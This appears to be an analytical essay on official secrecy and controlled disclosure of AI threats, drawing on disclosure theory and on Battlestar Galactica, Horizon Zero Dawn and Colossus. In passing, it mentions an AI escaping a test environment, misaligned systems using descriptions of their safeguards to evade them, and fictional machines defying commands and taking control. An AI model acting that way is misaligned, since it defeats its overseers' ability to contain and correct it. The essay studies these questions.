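# Keeping AI Threats Secret from the Public: Official Secrecy and Controlled Disclosure in Fiction and in Real Institutions

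## What can be kept secret about an AI threat, and from whom

Secrecy about AI threats means withholding true information about dangerous AI systems, or about dangers that AI systems have uncovered. The companies, governments and scientific bodies that do this usually practise controlled disclosure, which means releasing only some of the information, to chosen people at chosen times. Films, television and games depicted the problem well before AI developers had to face it, and most of the real cases date from 2025 and 2026.

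Suppose a developer tells an official at a national cybersecurity agency, in confidence, that its newest AI system can break into an operating system used by hospitals, banks and ministries. The official could tell only the firm that maintains the operating system. She could also warn the hospitals, brief a legislative committee, or call a press conference. Anyone she tells might do something useful with the news, but might also pass it to someone who wants to exploit the flaw before it is fixed. She also doesn't know whether a hostile intelligence service has already built a similar system. If one has, her silence protects very little.

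### What there is to hide

The official holds several separate pieces of information. The first is that the threat exists. The second is the technical detail, meaning which flaws the system found and how to exploit them. There may also have been an incident, such as a test in which the system got out of its test environment and into a real company's network. Finally, her agency has rules for judging danger, meaning the tests it runs and the score at which it calls a system too dangerous to release.

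She can publish any of these and keep the rest. Anthropic, an AI developer, announced benchmark results and a large jump in cyber capability for its Mythos model before releasing it, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

The reason for hiding the technical details of an AI threat is fairly obvious. The usual argument for hiding even its existence rests on the idea of an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or lets someone cause it. The obvious kind is a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no such detail. Once somebody has shown that a nuclear bomb is possible, others know that trying to build one can succeed. Bostrom adds the attention hazard,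 which can arise even from published material. An attacker does not know which of many possible methods work, so pointing to a good one saves him the search.

A one-line announcement from the official could therefore help an attacker even though it would give away no code. Competent attackers already know that AI systems can find software flaws, so repeating that would help them little, but naming the operating system would help them more.

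There is a case for keeping the rules for judging danger secret, since a developer that knows the exact test can prepare its system to pass. But the rules may barely exist. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the EU AI Act, California's law SB 53 and the commitments from the Seoul AI Safety Summit all call for developers to assess large-scale risks, but largely leave the method undefined. The EU's Code of Practice asks for "state of the art" methods without saying what those are. When an agency doesn't say how it judges danger, outsiders can't tell whether it is keeping a method secret or doesn't have one.

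### The audiences

Arguments for secrecy generally start from the attackers, who are hard to tell apart from defenders. One phone call can warn the firm that maintains the operating system, but the thousands of technicians who must install the repair are defenders too, and nobody can warn all of them without also warning the attackers.

An organisation that the AI system has already broken into has an especially strong claim to hear about it, and may have no other way to find out, because a copied database looks the same as it did before. Dave Aitel, of the security firm Immunity, illustrated the problem on a mailing list about software flaws. He asked whether his reader knew if he had been hacked that day, and whether he knew if Aitel had stolen his chair, a theft the reader would have noticed.

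There are reasons both to tell rival firms about a threat and to keep it from them. A rival may have a system with the same abilities and need to check it at once, but it may also treat the news as a reason to hurry. Charnock and colleagues have a similar worry that if a developer reveals it has shifted a lot of computing power to its internal AI research, competitors may feel compelled to speed up theirs.

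Legislators matter because they can overrule the person keeping the secret, and an official can brief them in private. Telling the public also tells every other audience, so it is almost impossible to undo.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers give the public general summaries of the AI systems they use internally, and give regulators and auditors the details. As an example of what a developer can gain from confiding in an outsider, they cite David Rein of the AI evaluation organisation METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. They also count AI systems whose aims diverge from their developer's as an audience, which older writing on secrecy had no reason to do. Such a system could use a description of its own safeguards to get around them.

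### Shallow and deep secrets

Whether people know that something is being kept from them makes a large difference. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew this distinction in 1988, mainly with contracts and private disputes in mind. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance, but not what anyone said, the discussion is a shallow secret. She can ask about it or start looking for another job. If she has no idea that the meeting took place, it is a deep secret, and no amount of vigilance will help her.

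Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, applied the distinction between deep and shallow secrets to government secrets. A state secret is often deep for some people and shallow for others, so he treats depth as a matter of degree. It depends on how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it.

The second of these is easy to underrate. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leadership and a few people in the White House know, they all have similar habits and loyalties. Adding a handful of Justice Department lawyers hardly changes the number of people who know, but the lawyers' job is to enforce the law, and they may well object or take the matter to others. By the same reasoning, the cybersecurity official may do more to make her secret shallow by briefing two members of a legislative committee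 than by briefing forty colleagues in her own office.

Pozen concludes that governments can defend many shallow secrets but have much more difficulty defending deep ones. That seems right but incomplete. The legal scholar Jenny-Brooke Condon draws attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal or possibly illegal government conduct, and knowing that such a secret exists does not by itself remedy the conduct. An agency that admits it is withholding something about an AI system also takes a security risk, because attackers can see the admission. An adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer, as Bostrom warns, that the hidden idea is valuable, and try harder to find it.

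How deep a secret is also depends on how broadly one describes it, a problem for which Pozen admits he has no general answer. It is no secret that AI systems can find software flaws, but the fact that a particular system can enter a particular hospital's network tonight might be a very deep secret. An agency that wants to look open can always choose the broader description.

### Common knowledge

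Everyone can know a fact without it being common knowledge. Common knowledge also requires that everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. This distinction explains why announcing something people already knew can have large effects.

Suppose that twenty hospitals share a system for exchanging patient records, and that each has privately heard that an AI system can break into it. None disconnects, because a hospital that did so alone would lose access to the others' records, and its director would have to justify the disruption with only a rumour as evidence. Then the health ministry announces the weakness, and the hospitals disconnect together. The directors have learned nothing new about the software, but each now knows that the other nineteen have heard the announcement and expect her to act on it, and she can no longer claim afterwards that nobody told her.

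Some social pretences survive only while shared knowledge stays unacknowledged, and Bostrom calls the harm that acknowledgement can do a "recognition hazard". In his example, two gentlemen are in a small room and one breaks wind. Both know, but they can carry on as long as neither has to admit it. A government that declines to confirm what newspapers have already printed may be relying on the same effect. Sometimes it has decent reasons, because publicly acknowledging a bank's weakness can set off a run even when every depositor already suspected it.

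### Swire's model: who gains more from disclosure

The official still cannot tell from this whether publishing would make the hospitals safer. The older argument over disclosing software flaws is useful here, because people in computer security have debated it at length. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire started from two slogans that cannot both hold everywhere. Programmers say "there is no security through obscurity", while a Second World War slogan warned that "loose lips sink ships".

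In his model, a disclosure can help attackers by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and it can help defenders by teaching them the repair or alerting more of them to the problem. Rating each effect as high or low gives four situations.

| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain: facts that anyone can already look up | Open source: program code that outsiders can read and correct |
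| **Much help to attackers** | Military: the position of hidden defences | Information sharing: warnings that agencies exchange about a threat |

How much a disclosure helps attackers depends largely on whether they get to try again. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an earlier draft by Swire (2001), explains this with a pit covered in leaves. The pit works well on the first trespasser. If he survives or has a friend watching, the next trespasser walks around it, and if somebody posts its location on the internet, the pit is useless. The defender can dig new pits between attacks so that each visit is like the first. A hidden camera is different because an intruder can pass it many times without learning anything.

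Most computer defences resemble the pit. Anyone can buy a copy of a popular program and attack it at home thousands of times for almost nothing, which is why programmers tend to prefer openness. But this argument depends on everyone being able to search for flaws easily. If only one AI system can find a certain class of flaw, those flaws may stay hidden until another system matches it, and secrecy gives defenders some time. How much time depends on how quickly other developers catch up, which the official can only guess.

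The case for openness assumes that disclosure gives attackers little they didn't already have, improves the design of defences, and spreads those defences to other users. Swire accepts that any of these assumptions can fail. A hospital with no technical staff, for example, may read the warning and be unable to act on it. Swire's model is also rough. It uses high and low rankings without numbers, which is why *Swire on Disclosure*, a friendly commentary on the Shostack + Friends Blog, called it "semi-mathematical". Two reasonable people could therefore classify the same flaw differently.

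*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* reports that full disclosure of a security flaw made attacks spread faster, reach more of the potential targets and begin sooner after someone reported the flaw. The total volume of attacks did not change, so publication seems to have made attacks happen earlier, which is a problem for anyone who needs a month to install a repair. The effect was stronger when many flaws came out at once and security staff were dividing their attention. An AI system that finds flaws in bulk could easily create those conditions.

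### Shevlane and Dafoe: when there is no quick repair

In February 2019 the AI developer OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It called the policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security. Its critics drew on the same field to argue that publication would help defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe objected in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that both sides were treating AI research like a software flaw.

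Shevlane and Dafoe's framework is more detailed than Swire's. On the attackers' side, it begins with whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another, and then whether they could use it. Those who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that some other group would soon have published the same thing. They argue that a researcher should ask what decision she would want the whole field to adopt.

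How much disclosure helps defenders also depends on their prior knowledge and skill, how many more people will work on a solution, whether one exists, and how much money and effort it takes to get it to everyone who needs it.

By this accounting, software flaws are well suited to disclosure. Programmers can often write a repair within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. A weakness in door locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy he could offer was to give up having a master key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible for publishing the method, but publishing was normal in computer security, the field he came from.

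Shevlane and Dafoe think that many misuses of AI are more like the locks. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the way people recognise one another by voice, which no company can fix with an update. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it could involve monitoring private calls and flagging innocent ones, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argue that publishing AI research will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

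The paper bases its conclusion on security alone and sets aside other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and civilian control over science. It also deals mainly with deliberate misuse. According to an appendix, if the danger is a defect in the AI system itself, the developer or other researchers can repair the system, which makes the case somewhat more like software.

The official's problem falls partly on each side. Each flaw the AI system finds is an ordinary software flaw that the maintainer can repair, but no one can patch the system's ability to find the next one. The argument for publishing relied mainly on the speed of repair, which is no longer a safe assumption if flaws arrive faster than maintainers can deal with them.

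### The reasons people give

The reason officials give most readily for secrecy is the risk of misuse, which much of the argument above concerns. They may also fear panic, though whether people do panic at bad news is an empirical question. Competition is another motive. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* separates it from security, since a firm may hide something to stay ahead in the market even when publishing it would endanger nobody. Officials may also want to avoid embarrassment, but they seldom give that as a reason and can easily present it as one of the others. Bostrom counts reputational damage among the information hazards and thinks that fear of it prolonged the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Swire argues in the 2001 draft that because government agencies face no market test, they have strong incentives to keep more secret about computer security than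 is good for society.

The plainest reason for disclosure is defence, because people who know of a weakness can repair it or shut the machine down. Another reason is accountability. Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosures create a record that outsiders can use to check a developer's later claims and conduct.

Consent is another reason to disclose a threat. Pozen observes that citizens of a democracy may claim access to a state secret simply as citizens, because the government acts in their name and with their money. Some would accept a weaker condition, that a secrecy policy's makers could justify it in public. The disclosure needed for consent can be quite different from the disclosure needed for protection. A private call to the maintainer of the operating system might be enough to protect against the threat, but it would give no say to the people whose medical records are at stake.

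The last common reason is trust. Charnock and colleagues expect developers that describe their internal use of AI, and the safeguards around it, to earn more trust than those that say nothing. But they concede that an honest account of systems working with little human oversight could attract unwelcome scrutiny from regulators and the public.

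## Battlestar Galactica: a fleet that is not told its enemy looks human

*Battlestar Galactica* is an American science fiction series about the last survivors of a war with machines. Ronald D. Moore and David Eick produced it as a remake of a 1978 show, starting with a three-hour miniseries in December 2003. People built the machines, called Cylons, for dangerous work and later used them as soldiers. The Cylons rebelled, fought their makers to an armistice and then kept out of sight for forty years.

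In the miniseries, the Cylons return, sabotage the military's computer network, and kill almost everyone on humanity's twelve planets with nuclear weapons. About 50,000 people escape in a convoy of civilian ships escorted by the Galactica, an old warship that survived because its computers were never networked. William Adama commands the Galactica, and Laura Roslin, an education secretary who was forty-third in the line of succession, becomes president.

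### What Adama and Roslin know

Adama is loading weapons at a remote depot called Ragnar when an arms dealer, Leoben Conoy, attacks him. Radiation that doesn't affect people is making Conoy ill, and Adama works out that he is a new type of Cylon that looks, sounds and behaves like a human. Adama later receives an unsigned note saying that there are only twelve models. Each model exists in many identical copies, so anyone with a photograph of one can recognise the rest.

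A few other people know, including Roslin, Adama's deputy Colonel Saul Tigh and the scientist Gaius Baltar. They also have a second face to look for, that of Aaron Doral, a public relations man on the Galactica whom the crew left behind at Ragnar after Baltar accused him of being a Cylon. Baltar had no evidence, but he turns out to be right. Nobody tells the rest of the fleet, or even Sergeant Hadrian, who heads the Galactica's security.

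The secret leaks anyway. In "33", the first regular episode, the fleet has been running for five days, and the crew are already gossiping that Cylons now look like people. The captions in the University of Auckland's *Battlestar Galactica* (2022) include a story, traced to a marine, about a man abandoned at Ragnar. One pilot jokes that her colleague Boomer must be a Cylon because she never seems tired. Boomer is one, though she doesn't know it. The rumour does little good because it comes without a photograph, so a guard who believed it still wouldn't know whom to stop.

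Adama later explains that he hadn't known whom to trust, and Roslin expects the news to cause panic. The Cylons already know what they look like, so neither reason has much to do with keeping information from them. They also know that the humans have identified Doral as a Cylon, because other Cylons collect him from Ragnar after the Galactica leaves. By Swire's reasoning, an announcement would help the attackers very little and the defenders a good deal. The case for silence therefore depends almost entirely on how the survivors would treat one another if they knew.

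Adama has also invented a secret. He has told the survivors that the military knows the way to Earth, a legendary thirteenth colony, and has always kept its location classified. When Roslin challenges him in private, he admits that Earth is a myth and that he wanted to give people hope. The lie is believable partly because people expect a military to keep secrets.

### The bombing

Fandom's *Litmus*, a scene-by-scene guide to the sixth episode, sets the episode sixteen days after the Cylon attack. A group of civilians lands on the Galactica, and a marine checks their identification and lets through a man who looks exactly like Doral. The man walks down a crowded corridor that Hadrian has just passed through. Tigh recognises him and quietly telephones for marines, but Adama also recognises him and calls out his name. The man turns round, reveals a vest packed with explosives and sets it off.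 Three people die and thirteen are injured.

The marine at the landing deck had the best chance of stopping him but had no reason to look for him. There had been earlier warnings. The Federalist's *Revisiting Battlestar Galactica Litmus and Six Degrees of Separation* (2018) mentions the sabotage of the ship's water tank and a bomb in Boomer's spacecraft.

Adama now tells Hadrian about the human-looking Cylons and puts her in charge of the investigation. She asks for an independent tribunal and for permission to question people without interference from command. She also asks him to tell the public, so that the whole fleet can look for other copies of Doral. He grants the first two requests and says he will consider the third. According to the guide *Battlestar Galactica* on the website The Logbook, he decides to go public against the advice of Tigh and Roslin. Roslin nevertheless makes the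 announcement at a press conference, where she shows photographs of Doral and Leoben.

Den of Geek's *Battlestar Galactica season 1 episode 6 review* calls the bombing a consequence of leaving the rumours unconfirmed. That is a little too strong, since a marine with a photograph of the bomber might still have missed him. But few precautions would have been easier than giving the marines that photograph.

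### The tribunal

Roslin has misgivings about the tribunal from the start. She has learned from twenty years in politics that such bodies always find someone to blame, and she doesn't think the fleet would accept a verdict of no fault after such a prominent attack.

Hadrian begins sensibly by establishing that someone got through an open hatch to a weapons locker, killed the marine guarding it and took explosives. Galen Tyrol, who runs the hangar deck, should have made sure the hatch was shut. He was meeting Boomer, in an affair that Tigh had forbidden, and his crew give contradictory accounts of where he was because they are covering for him. Hadrian takes the lies for evidence of a conspiracy and accuses Tyrol of collaborating with the Cylons. He refuses to answer, citing his right not to incriminate himself. To protect Tyrol, a deckhand named Socinus then changes his story and says he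 left the hatch open himself.

Hadrian next summons Adama. She asks why he didn't tell the public, or even his own security staff, about the Cylons. He replies that he couldn't trust anyone, and that it's speculation to say the bombing could have been prevented. When she asks whether he allowed Tyrol's affair, he calls the inquiry a witch-hunt and shuts it down. The tribunal members object that they are independent and that he has no power to close the inquiry. The marine on duty obeys Adama anyway and takes Hadrian to her quarters.

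In the speech quoted in Battlestar Wiki's *Litmus*, Adama tells Hadrian that the law's purpose is to protect citizens, not to persecute them. He has a point, but he is also closing the only inquiry in which anyone has made him answer for the secret. Moore asked on his blog in 2005 whether Adama was wrong to dissolve a lawful tribunal or was defending a larger idea of justice, and left the question open. Later, in the second-season episode "Pegasus", Adama asks an admiral to give two of his men a trial by jury, and she cites his closure of the tribunal when she refuses.

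Roslin holds a second press conference and blames the bombing on Socinus's negligence. Tyrol insists to Adama that Socinus lied to protect him. Adama answers that Socinus must have lied under oath on one occasion or the other, and leaves him in prison. Tyrol stays free because the ship needs him. So the public hears the truth about the Cylons and then, almost immediately, an official account of the bombing based on a confession that is probably false.

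### Baltar's test

There are photographs of only two of the twelve Cylon models. To identify the others, the fleet depends on Baltar, who is building a test to tell Cylons from people.

Baltar is a bad person to depend on. Before the war he gave his lover access to the military's computers. She was a Cylon, and that access allowed the attack to succeed. Nobody in the fleet knows this, and he will do almost anything to hide it. A vision of her that only he can see gave him the idea for the test. After the bombing, another officer suggests that Baltar's laboratory may have been the target, and Baltar considers destroying the test himself and blaming the Cylons.

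Baltar had already given Roslin advice that served his own interests in the episode "33". The Cylons find the fleet every 33 minutes until a passenger ship with 1,345 people aboard fails to keep up, and then the attacks stop. When the ship reappears, a passenger asks to see Roslin about a traitor. Baltar urges her to cut off radio contact, arguing that the Cylons have been tracking the ship and may use its signal to send a computer virus. Adama agrees. The ship ignores orders to stop, the Galactica detects nuclear weapons on board, and Roslin has it destroyed. A day later, the Cylons still haven't come back. The advice may well have been sound, but it also silenced a man who could have exposed Baltar, and neither Roslin nor Adama knew that Baltar had anything to gain.

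Moore's plan for the test in *Series Bible*, a guide to the show's characters and stories, went further than the series did. He described Baltar's supposed ability to identify Cylons as "a complete hoax". Since nobody else would have a detector, Baltar could get rid of any enemy by "proving" that the person was a Cylon.

In the series as broadcast, Baltar's test works. In the episode "Flesh and Bone", he tests Boomer, finds that she is a Cylon and tells her that she is human. She shoots Adama at the end of the first season.

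This secret is much more closely held than the first. Only Baltar knows Boomer's result, so nobody can object to what he does with it, whereas the several people who knew about the human-looking Cylons could argue with one another about what to do. Roslin relies on the test for her most important decisions. After a captured copy of Leoben tells her that Adama is a Cylon, she suggests that Adama take the test first when it is ready. In *Mark Watches ‘Battlestar Galactica’*, Mark finds comedy in the suspicion that follows. But if Baltar had wanted to remove the fleet's commander, he might have done it by reporting a false result.

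Roslin could have reduced the danger without publishing anything. She could have had a second scientist read the results, or had Baltar test unlabelled samples that included one from the captured Leoben. These checks would have been useful even if Baltar had been honest, because he might have made a mistake.

### Whether to tell the fleet sooner

The best argument for waiting is that, for most of the sixteen days, an announcement would have given people reason to fear their neighbours but no way to clear anyone. They would have learned that there were twelve models and seen the faces of two. Everyone else would have remained a suspect, and the survivors could not get away from one another. Events after Roslin's announcement fit this concern. One of Tyrol's own crew starts to believe that Tyrol is a Cylon and calls his friends naive for doubting it. An inquiry into an open hatch turns within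 a few scenes into an inquiry into the commander.

The tribunal is weaker evidence for secrecy than it looks, though. Hadrian was investigating deaths that the secrecy may have helped to cause, and she had to do it immediately after learning that Cylons could look human. Her witnesses were lying about an affair, which they would have had to hide from any investigator. Jamahl Epsicokhan (2005) draws a different lesson from the episode in *Jammer's Review*, suggesting that it may simply have been a bad time to break military protocol. Hadrian was also closer to the truth than Adama allowed, since Boomer was a Cylon, even though Tyrol was innocent of collaboration.

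Disclosure also helps the fleet catch another copy of Leoben in "Flesh and Bone", because people have seen the photograph that Roslin released. The fleet could have had this benefit since Ragnar.

It's less clear how much the delay damaged trust. People in the fleet had grounds to wonder what else their leaders were hiding. But when public anger at the military becomes a plot of its own, in the second-season episode "Final Cut", it is because soldiers killed civilians aboard a ship called the Gideon. In the captions held by the University of Auckland, Roslin and Adama respond with more openness than before, offering a critical reporter unlimited access to Galactica and its crew.

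Hadrian asks Adama why he didn't tell the public and why he didn't tell his head of security. His reasons for not telling the public are at least arguable. He has much less excuse for not telling his head of security, who could have given the guards two photographs and ordered them to detain anyone who matched. Adama worried that the security staff might include a Cylon, but that Cylon would have learned mainly that the humans had identified Doral, which the Cylons already knew. He acted as if he had to tell either almost nobody or everyone, and he told almost nobody until a bomb forced him to tell the whole fleet.

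### What fiction can and cannot prove

Viewers can follow this decision more closely than most real ones because they know what each character knew on each day, including what Baltar is hiding while Roslin takes his advice. In a real case, that information might take decades to come out, if it ever did. The series is therefore useful for working out who needed which piece of information and what they could have done with it.

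The fleet became suspicious after the announcement because the writers decided it would, so the series can't show how often secrecy succeeds or how people react to frightening news. Researchers have to study those reactions in real emergencies. In comments from an official companion book, reproduced by Battlestar Wiki, Moore said the writers wanted the announcement to lead to paranoia and put civil liberties in doubt, as a parallel to events of the time. Eick wanted to explore how people exploit an outside threat to create fear for their own ends.

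The show's makers also had to save money because they had deliberately overspent on "33", and Moore explained that a trial is a cheap kind of episode to film. The tribunal is there partly for the budget, so it is a poor basis for predicting what follows disclosure.

The series is also biased in the other direction, because a secret in it almost has to end badly. In his plan for the series, Moore told his writers to "never, ever let the air out of the balloon". If Adama had kept quiet for sixteen days, found a reliable test and then told everyone, the story would have lacked the tension an episode needed.

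The tribunal's whole theory was that the bomber had taken his explosives from the Galactica's locker. The same producers changed the facts of the bombing in a 2009 film, *The Plan*, in which the vest exists before the Cylon receives his orders.

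## Horizon Zero Dawn and Colossus: official lies about machines out of control

Adama mostly kept quiet about the human-looking Cylons. Officials who have lost control of machines lie to the public about them in the video game *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017) and in *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones that Joseph Sargent filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*.

Withholding information leaves people believing what they already believed, whereas lying means telling them something the speaker thinks is false so that they will believe it. If a cybersecurity official keeps a flaw to herself, the hospitals at risk may still check their own systems, but if she assures them that the systems are safe, they have a reason to stop checking.

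### A war to buy time

*Horizon Zero Dawn* takes place about a thousand years from now, when people live in tribes among animal-like machines. The player controls Aloy, a young hunter who explores ruins and plays recordings from an earlier civilisation. She learns that a company run by Ted Faro built war robots that could copy themselves and use living matter as fuel. According to PlayStation's *Horizon Zero Dawn*, an official recap of the story, a glitch made a swarm of them ignore human commands, and nobody had an override.

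Faro begged Elisabet Sobeck, a roboticist who used to work for him, to stop the swarm. She thought that was impossible, so she planned for the aftermath. Her Project Zero Dawn was an automated system run by an AI called GAIA. Once everything on Earth was dead, GAIA would find the swarm's deactivation codes by brute force, repair the air and water, and grow new people from frozen embryos. BreezeWiki's *Ted Faro* adds that Faro was reluctant to approve the plan until Sobeck threatened to tell the world that he had caused the disaster.

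The builders of Zero Dawn needed time, so General Aaron Herres, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, had approved Operation Enduring Victory, which sent civilians to slow the swarm. Officials told the public, as Push Square summarises it, that Zero Dawn would save them, though the planners never intended that. People believed the project was a secret superweapon.

Zero Dawn was therefore a shallow secret, but people who thought a superweapon was coming had little reason to plan for anything else.

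Herres came to regret the deception, and he sent Sobeck a recorded statement after the swarm broke through the last defences. Gamer Guides lists a "Herres Testimonial" among the recordings that Aloy can find in the project's ruins. His regret did not help the people he had misled, and Sobeck already knew the truth.

### The soldier's letters

In the ruins of the military's command bunker, Aloy learns how officials maintained the lie. Fandom's *The Grave Hoard* describes the briefing room where Sobeck explained Zero Dawn to the Joint Chiefs. The bodies of the brigade that died defending the bunker are still near its entrance.

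Kotaku Australia transcribed six messages from the bunker between a Sergeant Guliyev and his wife. In his first letter, he tells her that his side only has to give Zero Dawn the time it needs, and then life will go back to how it was. In the second, he reports that the swarm is getting better at predicting the soldiers' moves, fewer soldiers are left, and the civilians they protect have lost hope. He is still fighting for her and for Zero Dawn, "whatever the hell that is".

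Military censors then edited both letters. Guliyev had written that his side would have "a shot at" turning the war around, and the censors cut those words so that his side seemed to be turning it around already. They changed his complaint about doing ten times the work for every soldier lost so that he was putting in "the work for everyone". He had also written that he remembered a time when civilians still had hope, and the censors cut the part about remembering.

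The edited letters are lies, even though almost every word in them is his own. The censors could claim that they had only withheld parts of what he wrote, but they joined the remaining pieces into statements he never made and meant his wife to believe them.

In a letter marked "rejected", his wife tells him that his messages sound recycled and that he never responds to her news of riots, or of something terrible in Dallas that the robots hadn't done. When she demanded to know whether he was alive, officials would say only that if his messages kept coming, he was "operational". The censors approved a different letter, in which she is proud of him and the children are still at school.

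Kotaku Australia sees her noticing as a small triumph of love. It also shows how hard the lie was to maintain. Officials could have kept Zero Dawn's real purpose secret by guarding a few documents, but to keep people believing the war was going well, they had to control what married couples wrote to each other. Even so, she could tell something was wrong, though not what.

### The argument for the lie

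The planners' reasoning has five premises:

1. The swarm will kill everyone on Earth, and nobody can stop it in time.
2. GAIA can bring back life, including human life, if its builders have long enough to finish.
3. They will have long enough only if huge numbers of civilians fight.
4. Too few civilians will fight if they know that they and their children will die anyway.
5. It is acceptable to deceive people who are certain to die if nobody will ever live again otherwise.

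If all five are true, the planners should lie. Endless Mode's *Horizon Zero Dawn and the Morality of Playing God* compares Sobeck's position with that of President Truman, who ordered the atomic bombings of Japan. The comparison makes the lie look worse than it is. Truman's bombs killed people who would otherwise have lived, at least for a while. Sobeck and Herres sent some people to die early, but the swarm was going to kill all of them within a couple of years. The planners mainly took away their chance to decide how to spend the time they had left.

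The lie depends most on the fourth premise, and the evidence for that premise is mixed. Guliyev kept fighting after he had lost most of his hope, but he still thought Zero Dawn might save his wife. Sobeck's scientists worked tirelessly even though they knew that nobody would survive, but they had shelter, and Push Square notes that their loved ones were with them. A civilian with a gun and a few minutes' training might well have gone home if told the truth.

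The planners couldn't easily have found out whether the lie was necessary, either. If they had told one city the truth to see whether its people kept fighting, the news might have spread to all the others. They had to guess that the lie was necessary, and they could no longer test that guess once they had told it.

They could also have said only that Zero Dawn was secret, that it needed time and that humanity's future depended on it, without promising to save anyone then alive. This would still have misled the many people who took it to mean they would be saved. But Guliyev fought for months without knowing what the project was, so the promise may not have been needed.

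### Consent and the lost choices

The most obvious objection is that the soldiers never agreed to what they were doing. Guliyev was willing to risk his life for his wife, and the planners used that willingness for a project that could do nothing for her. Nobody asked him whether he would fight for people born centuries later, though he might have agreed.

The planners could reply that asking would have defeated the purpose. That's true, but it also means they couldn't have defended the policy openly while it was in force. If a government announced in advance that it would invent a rescue plan in any hopeless war, nobody would believe its rescue plans, including the real ones.

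The lie also denied people other choices. In her rejected letter, Guliyev's wife says it isn't fair that he won't be with her "when the lights go out". If he had known the truth, he could have deserted and spent the last months with her. Others might have wanted to stop working, or to try their own plan to survive, however poor its chances. The planners would say that too many desertions would have ended human life for good. That is a serious answer, but it depends on the third and fourth premises, and the people making the sacrifice had no chance to dispute either.

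Austin (2019), in *Lies for the "Greater Good"*, examines how the game's governments and corporations justify lying about how far the plan would go. She also raises a less familiar objection, that their justification overrode the robots' claim to inherit the Earth. It's hard to give this objection much weight without some reason to think the swarm had interests.

### How sure the planners could be

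Players learn that the first premise is true because they explore the world after everyone has died, but Sobeck had only her calculations. The game's writers made her right, so the lie is much easier to defend than a real official's lie based on the same evidence would be.

Even in the story, the planners were badly wrong about who would survive. Fandom's *Odyssey Has Failed* reproduces a message in which Sobeck tells her senior staff that a ship leaving the solar system has been lost with its crew, its embryos and its copy of the archive of human knowledge. Her information came from Far Zenith, the group behind the ship. According to Fandom's *Samina Ebadji*, the sequel shows that the ship's copy of the archive is intact and that a girl has grown up on board learning from it.

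The planners accepted a false report about human survival that they had no way to check. This doesn't show that the people on Earth had a way out, since the ship could have carried only a tiny part of the population. The secrecy around Zero Dawn also meant that fewer outsiders could check the planners' own claims.

Some people still worked out part of the truth. Fandom's *Ron Felder* transcribes an interview at the Zero Dawn facility in which a man wrongly insists that the project must be a colony ship, but correctly concludes that it won't save him. He argues that nobody could build such a ship in time, that it would have no room for passengers, and that "no-one's getting off".

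Faro later uses a similar argument on the planners themselves. In a scene reproduced in TV Tropes' *Quotes / Horizon Zero Dawn*, he locks the senior scientists out of their own system with a clearance level they had never heard of. He has already destroyed every copy of the archive on Earth. He tells them that knowledge is a disease and that he is protecting the innocent people who will come later, then vents the air from the room.

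The archive also held the evidence that Faro had caused the catastrophe. He may have believed what he said about protecting people, but the scientists couldn't have known whether he was acting out of concern for future generations or to hide his guilt. The public would have had the same difficulty judging the motives of Herres and Sobeck, though theirs were much better.

### Colossus and the missing town

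In the film of *Colossus*, the American government gives an AI computer complete control of its nuclear weapons. Colossus sits inside the Rocky Mountains with its own reactor, behind defences meant to keep everyone out. The president proudly announces the machine and its purpose to the world, but later hides the fact that it has stopped obeying him.

Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian, and both governments let the machines communicate. The machines soon exchange messages that nobody can follow. The leaders fear that the machines are trading military secrets and cut the link. When they refuse to restore it, each machine fires a missile at the other's country. The leaders then restore the link, and Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but the American missile destroys a Siberian oil field and a nearby town.

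RetroZap's *Colossus* notes that both leaders lie about what happened. The Americans announce that a missile went off course during a test and destroyed itself. The Soviets say that a large meteorite hit the town.

Staying silent would have been difficult by then. Officials can keep quiet about a software flaw for months because nobody sees it, but people notice when a town disappears. Once a threat has visible effects, officials who are hiding it need a false explanation for them, so a policy of withholding information can turn into lying without anyone having planned it.

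The governments have a better reason for their second secret, a plan to disarm the missiles. Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, suggests secretly replacing the triggers with fakes during maintenance. Colossus is watching and listening to him, so a public announcement would ruin the plan. But Colossus and Guardian themselves fired the missiles that the governments lied about, so those lies hide the loss of control only from the public.

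Colossus ends both secrets itself. It arranges a worldwide broadcast, in which it introduces itself as "the Voice of World Control", demands obedience and offers humanity a choice between peace with plenty and "the peace of unburied dead". This is the public's first honest account of the danger. Colossus also reveals that it has known about the fake triggers all along, and it detonates two missiles as punishment, killing thousands. By the end, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project*, the two computers are in charge as a single entity.

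### Who gains, and whether the truth would have helped

The lie in *Horizon Zero Dawn* mainly benefits people who don't exist yet. It also benefits Faro, because his arrangement with Sobeck kept his part in the disaster from the public. The people who hear the lie gain some hope, but they give their labour and often the last months of their lives in return.

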